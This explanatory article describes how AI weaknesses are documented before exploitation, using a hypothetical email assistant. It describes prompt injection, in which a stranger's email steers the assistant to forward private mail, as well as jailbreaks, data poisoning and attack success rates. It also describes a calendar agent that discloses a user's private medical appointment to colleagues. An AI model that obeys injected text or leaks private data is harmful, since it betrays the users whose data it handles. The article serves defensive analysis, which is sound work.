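# Preventive risk analysis of AI systems: documenting weaknesses before they are exploited

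## What preventive risk analysis is

Preventive risk analysis is the practice of looking for weaknesses in an AI system and documenting them before anyone has used them to cause harm. The analyst reads design documents, published research and accounts of past failures, and does not interact with running systems. The resulting description covers which part of a system is weak, why it is weak, and what could happen if someone exploited it.

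For example, a company might build an email assistant on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. The assistant summarises the email its user received overnight, drafts replies and, with permission, sends them. Anyone who has the user's address can put a message in that inbox. An analyst can spot a problem from a diagram of the product alone, before anyone has attacked the assistant or been harmed. The model receives the user's request and a stranger's message together, as one stretch of text, and nothing in the design guarantees that it will follow the request and treat the message only as information.

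Preventive risk analysis should draw on past incidents in other products, because a failure in one product is evidence about others with the same design. A similar idea already exists in health care. The Joint Commission's *Innovative Combined Proactive Risk Assessment Identifies Vulnerable Points in Healthcare Processes* (2022) describes a study that separates reactive assessment, such as incident reports and root-cause analysis, from proactive assessment, which works through the ways a process might fail. According to the study, hospitals usually run the two independently and should combine them. PSNet's *Combined Proactive Risk Assessment (CPRA)* (2025) reports that researchers have found that studying many adverse events together exposes weaknesses in a system better than investigating one patient's case at a time.

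### Other names for the work

"Preventive risk analysis" is a description, not an established term in AI. The nearest established term is probably "prospective risk analysis", which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses for techniques that assess risks that have not yet occurred. Other industries often use these techniques, but according to the same paper, AI developers do not yet use them widely.

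Much preventive risk analysis goes by older names, such as threat modelling, which comes from software security. *What is threat modeling?*, written by the fifteen practitioners behind the Threat Modeling Manifesto, defines it as "analyzing representations of a system" to bring out concerns about security and privacy. A representation can be a diagram or a design document, so the analysis can be done from documents. Threat modellers first ask what they are working on and what can go wrong, and only then consider remedies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually assumes an adversary who intends harm.

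Hazard analysis comes from safety engineering and applies even when no one is attacking the system. One version, systems-theoretic process analysis, examines not only the failure of single parts but also how parts, people and surroundings combine to cause accidents.

Vulnerability research is a looser term that covers both breaking into systems and studying them on paper. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, is a clear example of the second kind. It divides the architecture of generative AI into components, from the training data to the user interface, and examines where and how weaknesses arise in each. It identifies 31 classes of weakness this way, whereas earlier catalogues started from known attacks.

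### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

People from several professions do this work, and they brought their own terms with them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared system of reporting AI flaws, defines four of these terms in a way that fits most of the field. The table gives shortened definitions, with an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | In the email assistant |
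|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour that lets a safety, security or other policy be violated | The assistant sometimes puts a meeting in its summary that no message mentioned |
| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident (safety engineers' word) | The assistant can send mail without asking first |
| Vulnerability | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident (security professionals' word) | Strangers' text enters the same input as the user's requests |
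| Incident | A real event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation | The assistant has sent a private letter to someone who should not have it |

"Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms. It covers problems whether or not a malicious person is behind them and whether or not they have done damage yet.

"Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same definition, word for word, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security professionals try to stop hostile surroundings from harming the system. A safety engineer would ask what the email assistant might do to the people who rely on it, and a security professional would ask what a stranger might do to the assistant.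 Both could easily write down the same condition. Khlaaf gives the safety view priority where harm to people is the main concern, because a threat to the system can count as one kind of hazard, but many hazards involve no threat.

The definitions of these terms are not settled. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of a vulnerability from a standard guide to disclosing software weaknesses. That definition nearly matches the FLARE-AI definition of a flaw, but it covers only security policies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves "vulnerability" for a weakness that a malicious actor could exploit. It defines a hazard as an event or activity, whereas Longpre and colleagues define it as a set of conditions. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) attributes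 the inconsistency to the lack of a widely accepted standard for classifying AI weaknesses, of the kind that ordinary software has had for years. Some cases are also hard to classify under any definition. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make a face harder for a recognition system to identify, but which someone may wear either for that reason or because it is sunny.

A model is a program that has learned from data to turn an input into a prediction, text or some other output. A system is the model plus everything around it, such as the email assistant's screen, its filters and its access to the mailbox. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent misuse of a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or putting a filter in front of it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A patch is a change that removes a specific vulnerability.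 An exploit is a working way to turn a vulnerability into harm, and documentary analysis describes vulnerabilities without developing exploits for them.

The distinction between model and system matters because some vulnerabilities appear only when a model is connected to other components. Musser and colleagues count these as AI vulnerabilities, along with those in the mathematics of the model itself. The email assistant has both kinds. Its model receives dozens of strangers' messages a day through the inbox, and would receive none if it could only chat with its owner.

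### What makes up a risk

Vulnerability is only one component of risk. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is useful for ranking dangers but gives little help in deciding what to change. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, therefore borrow a finer breakdown from research on natural disasters, in which risk requires a hazard, exposure and vulnerability all at once. The hazard is the source of potential harm, exposure is who or what could be harmed, and vulnerability is how susceptible those people or things are. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, the exposure is the towns on its slopes, and the vulnerability depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans.

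The main source of risk differs between AI systems. Zanotti and colleagues give three examples. A single error by a program that detects skin cancer can kill. Recommendation algorithms do little to any one person but reach nearly everyone online. Social robots for children and older people are fairly harmless in themselves, but their users are easily hurt.

Disaster researchers use "vulnerability" to mean a weakness in the people around a system, rather than in the system itself. Experts sometimes confuse the two senses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 specialists, and the median expert rated AI users "highly vulnerable" to attacks on AI systems. One participant objected that such attacks would certainly harm users, but that the question had been about vulnerability to the attack itself. "Susceptibility" is a safer word for the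 disaster researchers' sense.

With that word in place, the email assistant comes apart as follows. The hazard is the combination of two conditions: strangers' text enters the model's input, and the assistant has the power to act on the mailbox. Alhajjar and colleagues name both the context window, which is the text a model has in front of it at one time, and the machinery that fetches documents into it as major points of exposure to manipulation. (They use "exposure" in the ordinary security sense of an opening. The vocabulary really is a mess.)

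As disaster researchers use the term, exposure is everything the assistant can reach, perhaps ten years of emails, attachments and contacts, multiplied by the number of people who use the product. Susceptibility varies between users. Those who let the assistant send emails without review are more susceptible because they won't catch an odd draft, as someone who reads every draft probably would. Losing a mailbox that receives a bank's password resets is also worse than losing one full of newsletters.

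Each part suggests a different remedy. The company could remove the assistant's ability to send, keep it out of old folders, or make it ask for confirmation. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds a fourth part, response, which covers the measures that reduce the danger. For the assistant, response might include how fast the company could notice trouble and switch off sending for everyone.

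### What an analyst can describe and what is guesswork

Documents are most informative about the hazard. The product's design determines the route a message takes through it, and published research shows how models behave when someone plants text in their input. Documents cover perhaps half of what the analyst needs to know about exposure. They list the product's permissions, and the company knows how many customers it has, but nobody has an inventory of what is in those customers' mailboxes. The analyst mostly has to guess at susceptibility, because it depends on the habits of people they will never meet.

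Likelihood is the hardest part, and it affects all the others. An analyst cannot tell from a diagram how many strangers will try to manipulate the assistant or how often the model will comply. Khlaaf gives a more fundamental reason than missing statistics. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so analysts cannot derive the probability of a failure from the design. Khlaaf's example, a language model whose output treats some groups worse than others, has a likelihood of "occasional", which means anywhere from one in a thousand to one in ten. That hundredfold range reflects the uncertainty, but it gives little basis for planning a budget.

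Some developers are more confident. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework according to which a description of a product's architecture and development workflows should make it possible to identify hazards and then estimate the risk of each on a scale from 1 to 64. Identifying hazards this way is plausible, and the RAND study is a fair demonstration of it. But estimating the risks requires a likelihood for every hazard, which an architecture description does not contain.

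Touzet and colleagues split risk modelling into building scenarios, which trace the steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how bad each scenario is. Without the estimates, they argue, scenarios cannot support real decisions about trade-offs. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* similarly argues that a list of vulnerabilities does not explain how attackers use them, and recommends joining such lists to evidence from real incidents. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by contrast, advises developers to keep track of important risks even if they cannot yet measure them. This advice seems right, within limits. A company can decide not to let an AI system send email without knowing the precise odds of harm, but it could not use a record without estimates to choose between two expensive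 fixes.

The email assistant is also relatively easy to analyze because everyone knows what it is for. Zanotti and colleagues argue that analysis before deployment gets much harder with general-purpose models, which people use in ways their makers never foresaw. An analyst can trace a message through an email program, but a language model on its own has no comparable path to trace until somebody builds a product around it.

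### Anticipating the attacker

Well before language models became products, researchers in machine-learning security were debating how far anyone can anticipate an attacker. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get spam past simple filters and leave it readable. Spam then became an example of what Biggio and Roli call a reactive arms race, in which each defence comes after the attack it is meant to stop. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, spammers covered the images with visual noise, and defenders trained new filters on the look of the images themselves.

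*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) proposes that designers anticipate attacks before releasing a filter. The designer describes a plausible adversary's goal, knowledge and capability, works out which attacks that adversary would try, simulates them and prepares countermeasures. The paper calls this a what-if analysis. It is preventive but not purely documentary, because it relies on simulated attacks. Biggio, Fumera and Roli did not expect it to end the race between designers and attackers, but they hoped it would delay attackers, who would have to spend more time and skill finding the next weakness.

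Preventive risk analysis is weak because it relies on an imagined adversary. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) acknowledges that the approach doesn't account for what is unknown about the adversary or how the adversary changes. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) had already made a mathematical argument for reacting instead. The best defence prepared in advance depends on whether attackers want the largest profit or the best return on their effort, and a defender who guesses wrong protects the wrong things. Defenders can learn what attackers want by watching real attacks. However, the same paper contains a case in which the best advance defence slightly beats every reactive one. Its argument also assumes that the defender can tolerate early attacks while learning from them, and with the email assistant those attacks would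 harm someone whose mailbox was exposed.

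## What makes a vulnerability structural

A structural vulnerability is a weakness that comes from a system's design, data or training, so no single fix removes it. The email assistant has one because its model takes in strangers' text along with the user's requests. No faulty line of code causes this, so the assistant's maker can only lower the odds that an attack works and limit the damage if it does.

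An ordinary coding error is much easier to deal with than a structural vulnerability. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how such errors are usually fixed. Someone discovers a programmer's mistake, and the programmer corrects it with a fairly simple change to one part of the code, which goes out to users as a patch. If the email assistant showed customers each other's inboxes because of a faulty check on account numbers, the vulnerability would be serious, but one correction would remove it.

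A machine-learning model rarely has a faulty line of code to correct, because it learned its behaviour from data. Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that such models are less predictable than ordinary software. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software directly, so it mostly behaves as they expect, despite their mistakes. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's response to a new input, even one that closely resembles the training examples. Many models also respond differently to the same input if given it twice.

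A structural vulnerability is a condition that lets techniques such as jailbreaks work. A single jailbreak may depend on a quirk of one model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, but that researchers consistently find new ones. The structural vulnerability is whatever keeps making new jailbreaks possible, such as refusal training that covers only some of the ways to phrase a request.

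In AI governance, "structural risk" also refers to dangers that arise from how AI changes incentives and relations among companies, states and the public. For example, competition can push developers to release products before they finish testing. Such risks can exist even if no single system has a defect. Alhajjar and colleagues use the phrase in the engineering sense, to mean weaknesses inherent in machine learning.

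### The RAND study

Alhajjar and colleagues based their RAND study of July 2026 on this engineering sense of "structural". They examine the parts of a generative system in roughly the order developers build them: the training data, tokenisation (which cuts text into the short pieces a model processes), the layers of the transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), and the interfaces. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is one of the catalogues that start from attacks instead. Working from components lets an analyst notice a weakness that nobody has attacked yet.

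Most of the study's 31 classes of vulnerability differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws. Alhajjar and colleagues trace them to the statistical way in which models learn, the make-up of the data, and trade-offs in what developers train a model to do. For instance, when developers train a model to refuse more of the dangerous requests it receives, it often refuses more of the harmless ones too. Such weaknesses can persist across versions of a model and reappear in different products. The researchers acknowledge that some architectural weaknesses in older computer systems do the same, so structural vulnerabilities are not unique to AI.

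The study finds the greatest overall risk in training data. Someone who plants misleading or malicious material there during development can create a weakness that spreads to every product built on the model. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, explains that this is hard to notice because, unlike propaganda, the planted material can affect people who never see it. They encounter its effects later, in the output of a system trained on it. If the email assistant's maker licenses its model from a larger developer, the maker probably cannot inspect the training data.

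The email assistant's maker decides which messages and files the model receives, so it has far more control over the context window and document retrieval. The study ranks both alongside training data as priorities for protection.

Alhajjar and colleagues conclude that many of the vulnerabilities are "only partially patchable". They recommend checking where data came from, restricting what a system may do, and monitoring it continuously, but accept that these measures may reduce a vulnerability without removing it. They also want better logging, because existing tools miss many ways of exploiting a model. Because of the randomness that Rescorla describes, a system that resists an attack once may fail on the next try, so they advise testers to repeat attacks many times under varied conditions.

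Another RAND publication, *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, a guide for organisations that use AI, says that most real-world failures start in the "glue code", the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools, memory and data, though it gives no figures. This claim is compatible with the study's ranking, because the most dangerous weaknesses need not cause the most failures. The difference between model and code also matters for repairs, because the email assistant's maker cannot stop the model from confusing a message with a request but can easily change the code that lets the assistant send mail without asking.

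### An earlier list of differences

Lohn and Hoffman made a similar argument in March 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. They named four ways machine-learning vulnerabilities tend to differ from ordinary ones, and noted that each has exceptions.

Vulnerabilities in machine learning systems are harder to patch than those in ordinary software, and the patches often work only in part. For example, subtle visual noise can fool image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. The winning entry in one competition to fix this weakness needed additional training on over a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Altered images still fooled it more than half the time. Some computer hardware vulnerabilities have caused similar trouble. The fixes for Spectre and Meltdown came slowly and made machines slower.

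Lohn and Hoffman also expected many systems to stay vulnerable even when their vendors knew of the weakness. A complete fix may not exist, or it may be too expensive or reduce performance too much. A fix can also make another attack easier. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may help them make a tank appear where there is none. The brief compares such systems to old software that its vendor no longer supports. Britain's National Health Service was badly exposed to the WannaCry attack of 2017 because it relied on old Windows XP machines that had no patch available.

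A vulnerability in an AI system can also be specific to one user. A phone that adapts its face recognition to its owner may have a weakness that no other phone shares. Security teams normally find vulnerable machines by checking which version of a program each one runs, but that check is much less useful if every copy has learned something different.

Lohn and Hoffman considered demonstrations of attacks on machine learning less useful to real attackers than demonstrations of attacks on ordinary software. Someone might paint a missile launcher with a pattern that hides it from a recognition program, but a single frame taken from the wrong angle could reveal it.

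The points about patches and known weaknesses have held up well, and the RAND study repeats much of both. The other two points fit language models poorly. Providers run the most capable models on their own machines, and millions of people use the same model, so a weakness in it rarely affects only one user. Attacks on language models are also easier to carry out than attacks on cameras, because an attacker only has to supply text. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

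### Instructions and data in the same text

The email assistant's main weakness has been called "prompt injection" since 2022. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained its cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, one of its technical directors. Developers treat a model's response as if a firm boundary separated their instructions from the untrusted material in the same prompt, but current language models do not enforce one. A model repeatedly predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, so a sentence in a stranger's email can act as an instruction.

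Security professionals often compare this to SQL injection, a weakness known for nearly thirty years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL may get the database to run it. In both cases, data from an outsider is treated as an instruction.

David C considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection can be properly fixed. Developers can use parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's data, so the database never interprets the data as a command. This works because a database already handles commands and data differently, which a language model does not. Developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, but David C describes all of these as attempts to impose the distinction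 on a technology that lacks it. Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but they should assume that a language model will sometimes be confused, and should use conventional software to restrict what it can do. David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

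If the email assistant followed this rule, it could summarise a stranger's message but could not forward the user's old emails while doing so, because the stranger has no right to forward them. The rule would also make the product less convenient, since the assistant could no longer read and answer a message unsupervised. David C accepts such losses of convenience, and advises against using a language model at all where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

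### Whether anyone can solve prompt injection

Developers and official bodies mostly expect prompt injection to remain a problem. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's defences for a browser in which an AI agent clicks and types for the user. OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a group that publishes software security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI.

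*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) shows mathematically that no set of guardrails can robustly enforce a policy against every adversarial prompt. It extends Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite set of mathematical rules can derive every true mathematical statement. Vassilev's employer, NIST (2026), announced in June 2026 that a proof based on Gödel's logic supports a move to continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Vassilev's result rules out a perfect defence but does not establish how often a good one will fail.

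That failure rate has been falling quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Zero successes in 129 random trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%, however, and attackers do not choose their targets at random. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks against Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) stated that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer measure much improvement.

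Strong results in one product do not guarantee them in another. On 1 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher had induced Anthropic's programming agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. The problem has become much smaller in some settings, but it is too early to call it solved.

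### Hard cases for the definition

#### A filter that almost always works

A weakness may be structural even if a filter stops nearly every attack, because the definition depends on the cause and not on how often attacks succeed. Anthropic published results for its browser extension with and without safeguards. An automated attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. In a later test of Opus 4.8, which VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, the rate was 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The safeguards greatly reduced successful attacks, but the model behind them was still easy to manipulate.

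A low success rate can still mean many successful attacks. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, an attacker who sends a thousand hostile emails can expect about five to work, assuming they are like the ones in the test. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, agrees that training has made attacks much harder. But 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail, so Willison still advises against any product in which one successful attack could cause irreversible damage. For an assistant that only sorts newsletters, a 0.5% success rate may be low enough, and it would hardly matter whether the weakness is structural.

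Better training complicates the case for calling the weakness structural. The documentation that VentureBeat describes also compares models without safeguards, and their rates range from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 5.9% for Mythos Preview. If later training brought the rate to zero and kept it there against new attacks, it would be reasonable to drop the label. An analyst should therefore say which kind of system the label applies to and when they applied it.

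#### Memorised training data

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which may include private details such as a phone number. The developer could stop one such leak by deleting the number from the data and retraining the model, but the new model could still memorise someone else's number. The tendency to memorise is structural, and the leak of one number is an instance of it.

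Whether a vulnerability is structural should not depend on the price of correcting it. Lohn and Hoffman describe a bug that affected GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. OpenAI could have corrected the data and retrained the model, but decided that the bug did not justify the estimated cost of $4.6 million. The brief treats this as part of the same problem as weaknesses that have no complete fix, which makes sense for users, who remain exposed in either case. Under the definition here, though, a bug that one round of retraining would remove is expensive rather than structural. The distinction matters less in practice when retraining is very expensive. Rescorla puts the cost of initially training today's models at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

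#### A weakness that many vendors share

If models from several companies have the same weakness, it may have a common cause, such as similar training methods or overlapping data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave discuss jailbreaks that transfer from one vendor's model to another's, which is hard to explain by a mistake at one company. However, a shared weakness is not necessarily structural, since an ordinary bug in a widely used software library could also affect many companies until someone patched it.

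A structural weakness can also be limited to one model. If a developer trained a single model on poisoned data, the resulting weakness could spread through that model's behaviour and have no simple repair, even though competing models lacked it. Vendors can differ even where their designs are similar. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of the four leading models tested. Knowing whether a weakness is shared helps an analyst look for its cause, but the classification must still depend on the cause.

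### The dispute over fixing jailbreaks

People who agree that jailbreaks are a lasting problem disagree about how fixable they are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Their reply draws on experience, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers. However, the article gives no figures for how well these methods work.

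A developer can block a class of jailbreaks without removing the condition that makes further classes possible. OpenAI, for example, trained an automated attacker that discovered a new class of prompt injection attacks on its browser. It then trained the browser's model against them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and sent the update to all users, even though it does not expect to find a complete fix for prompt injection.

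Google is probably right that removing the underlying weakness would take long-term research. But that is a poor reason to reject reports of particular jailbreaks, because a developer that can block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples still needs those examples.

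## How a weakness is documented without exploiting it

Documentary analysis records a weakness without including a working prompt, which a jailbreak report normally supplies. Researchers have published several procedures for this kind of analysis. Some start from what an attacker could obtain, others from how the parts of a system might conflict or from what has already gone wrong elsewhere.

### Starting from assets

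In security, an asset is anything an attacker might want to read, change or block. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) lists eight types of asset in an AI system: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, training settings, the criteria for testing or monitoring the model, and the results of that testing. Test results are included because an attacker can learn from them where the model fails.

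The three researchers, from the chip maker Intel, also describe nine capabilities that an attacker might gain over an asset. Four are degrees of reading, from seeing the whole asset to noticing only how often someone uses it. Another four are degrees of writing, and the last is the ability to withhold the asset from others. One form of writing, "contribute", means adding to an asset without being able to read the rest of it, and is especially important for language models.

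A stranger who writes to the email assistant's user fits this description. The stranger controls every word of one message but cannot see the user's request or the other messages in the model's input. The stranger can only add to that input, but this is enough for prompt injection. It also gives the stranger some influence over the output, which depends on the input.

The analyst begins with an ordinary threat model of the product and notes which assets each vulnerability affects and what capability it would give an attacker. The analyst then follows the dependencies between assets. For instance, someone who can rewrite the training data can also influence the model that learns from it, though usually with less control than they have over the data. Finally, the analyst compares these capabilities with those that known attacks require. This produces a list of the attacks that the product's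 vulnerabilities make possible, with the cause of each.

The procedure also covers components that the analyst cannot inspect. If the email assistant's maker licenses its model from another company, the maker writes down its assumptions about that model's security and justifies each one.

Most other frameworks start from an attack and ask how someone could carry it out against a particular product, so the analyst has to examine the product again for every new attack. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue for starting from assets, mainly because the analyst can then examine the product once and reuse the notes. That seems a real advantage when researchers publish new attacks so often. But the notes can only cover vulnerabilities already in the threat model, and the nine capabilities describe what an attacker could do, not how likely it is.

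### Hazard analysis from safety engineering

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of safety engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the theory holds that most accidents in complex software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken part. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that a loss can occur even when every component works properly.

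Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, give the everyday example of an AI agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send email. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change, disclosing the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and its calendar and email tools both worked.

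Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. It has four stages, which would look roughly like this for the calendar agent:

1. The analyst lists the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Doshi and colleagues find the losses by asking what each person expects. The user expects privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Colleagues expect to hear about changes promptly, so a late notice is another. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, for example that the agent must not put private details in its notices.
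2. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. Here the user instructs the agent, and the agent instructs the calendar and the email service.
3. For every command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. If the agent sends no notice, a colleague turns up for a meeting that has moved. If it sends one, the notice may reveal too much. Duration hardly applies to a single email, so the analyst can leave that question blank.
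4. The analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur. The model may fail to recognise that an appointment's title is sensitive, or the designers may have assumed that users never keep private appointments in a work calendar.

The finished record links each cause to an unsafe command, a hazard and a loss. Mylius considers these links one of the method's main benefits, because they show which parts of the analysis need revising when the system changes. The causes also lead to safety requirements, which the company can build into the product if the analysis happens early enough.

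Doshi and colleagues then turn the requirements into rules that ordinary software could enforce. One rule treats an event's details as private from anyone not attending, and another requires an email to every attendee after each change. They describe the agent in Alloy, a language for checking logical models. Without the rules, Alloy quickly finds sequences of actions that leak private data; with the rules, it finds none. This result applies only to a simplified model of the agent and to sequences of limited length. It also depends on correct labels, since a rule about private data cannot protect an appointment wrongly marked as public.

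There is little evidence yet on how well STPA works for AI in practice. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, and the estimate was made in hindsight. Mylius analysed a scenario from a published paper and recommends a trial on a real system, with information from its developers. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found similar causes.

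Mylius found in 2025 that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. In June 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* still described the use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for identifying hazards, on frontier AI as recent.

Mylius expects language models to take over part of the work, because STPA divides it into small, clearly defined tasks. That would make the analysis cheaper, but it would add another system to analyse. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to AI tools that help with hazard analysis and finds several hazards. A tool might email a report with unresolved errors, or someone might steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system, which is essentially the same problem as with the email assistant.

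### Estimating probability and severity

STPA does not assign probabilities. Nuclear engineers and the aerospace industry use probabilistic risk assessment for that. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a version for AI as a spreadsheet.

The taxonomy of hazards has four main categories. Capabilities are what a system can do, and domain knowledge is the information it has about fields such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act, such as access to a mailbox. Impact domains are the people, institutions and natural systems that it could harm. For each item in these categories, assessors ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They consider harm from systems that do something too well and from systems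 that do it badly.

Assessors then trace a path from the system to the harm. One of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples would apply to the email assistant with few changes. A document retrieval system takes in a document containing a malicious person's instructions. During a routine request, the system retrieves that document, follows the instructions and forwards private data to someone who should not have it.

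To estimate how likely a weakness is to lead to harm, assessors break the path to harm into steps. In a simplified case, they multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that misuse causes harm. Test results can help estimate the probability of individual steps. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, that would be partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to do so.

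Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands instead of exact figures. Severity has six levels, from at least one death or $10 million in damage up to at least 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. Likelihood has nine levels, most of which span a factor of ten. The highest covers odds of one in ten or higher, and the second lowest covers odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. The spreadsheet combines severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

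The report card gives the highest risk level for each group of hazards and for the system as a whole. It also sorts the risks into six kinds of damage to society, such as failures of critical infrastructure. A separate table counts the scenarios at each severity and likelihood, and a log records the assessors' reasons. Using the highest level prevents a grave scenario from being averaged out. It also means the headline figure describes the worst scenario assessed and is not a forecast of total harm.

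These scales are too coarse for many product decisions. If the email assistant sent one private letter to the wrong person, the damage would normally fall far below the lowest severity level. The company could add up the damage across all its users, but it would still need a finer scale to choose between two versions of the product. The spreadsheet was also an early version and presumably contains a mistake, since severity level four requires 12 million people to be out of work for a year, while level five requires only 15,000.

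Multiplication can also compound mistakes. If assessors place each of three steps one band too high, their final estimate may be about a thousand times too high.

### Classifying past incidents

In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) start from failures that have already happened. Their main source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 reports. They read the incidents' descriptions and tags and sorted the incidents by hand into 29 groups of vulnerabilities across seven domains: input and data, model behaviour, outputs and interfaces, security, privacy, infrastructure, and human factors.

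The largest group is toxic or misleading output, with 66 incidents, followed by discriminatory outcomes with 57 and prompt injection with 42. The smallest is misplaced trust encouraged by a user interface, with 2. Muhammad and colleagues write that they mapped all of the more than 1,200 incidents, but the counts for the 29 groups add up to 624, so about half of the incidents are missing from the table.

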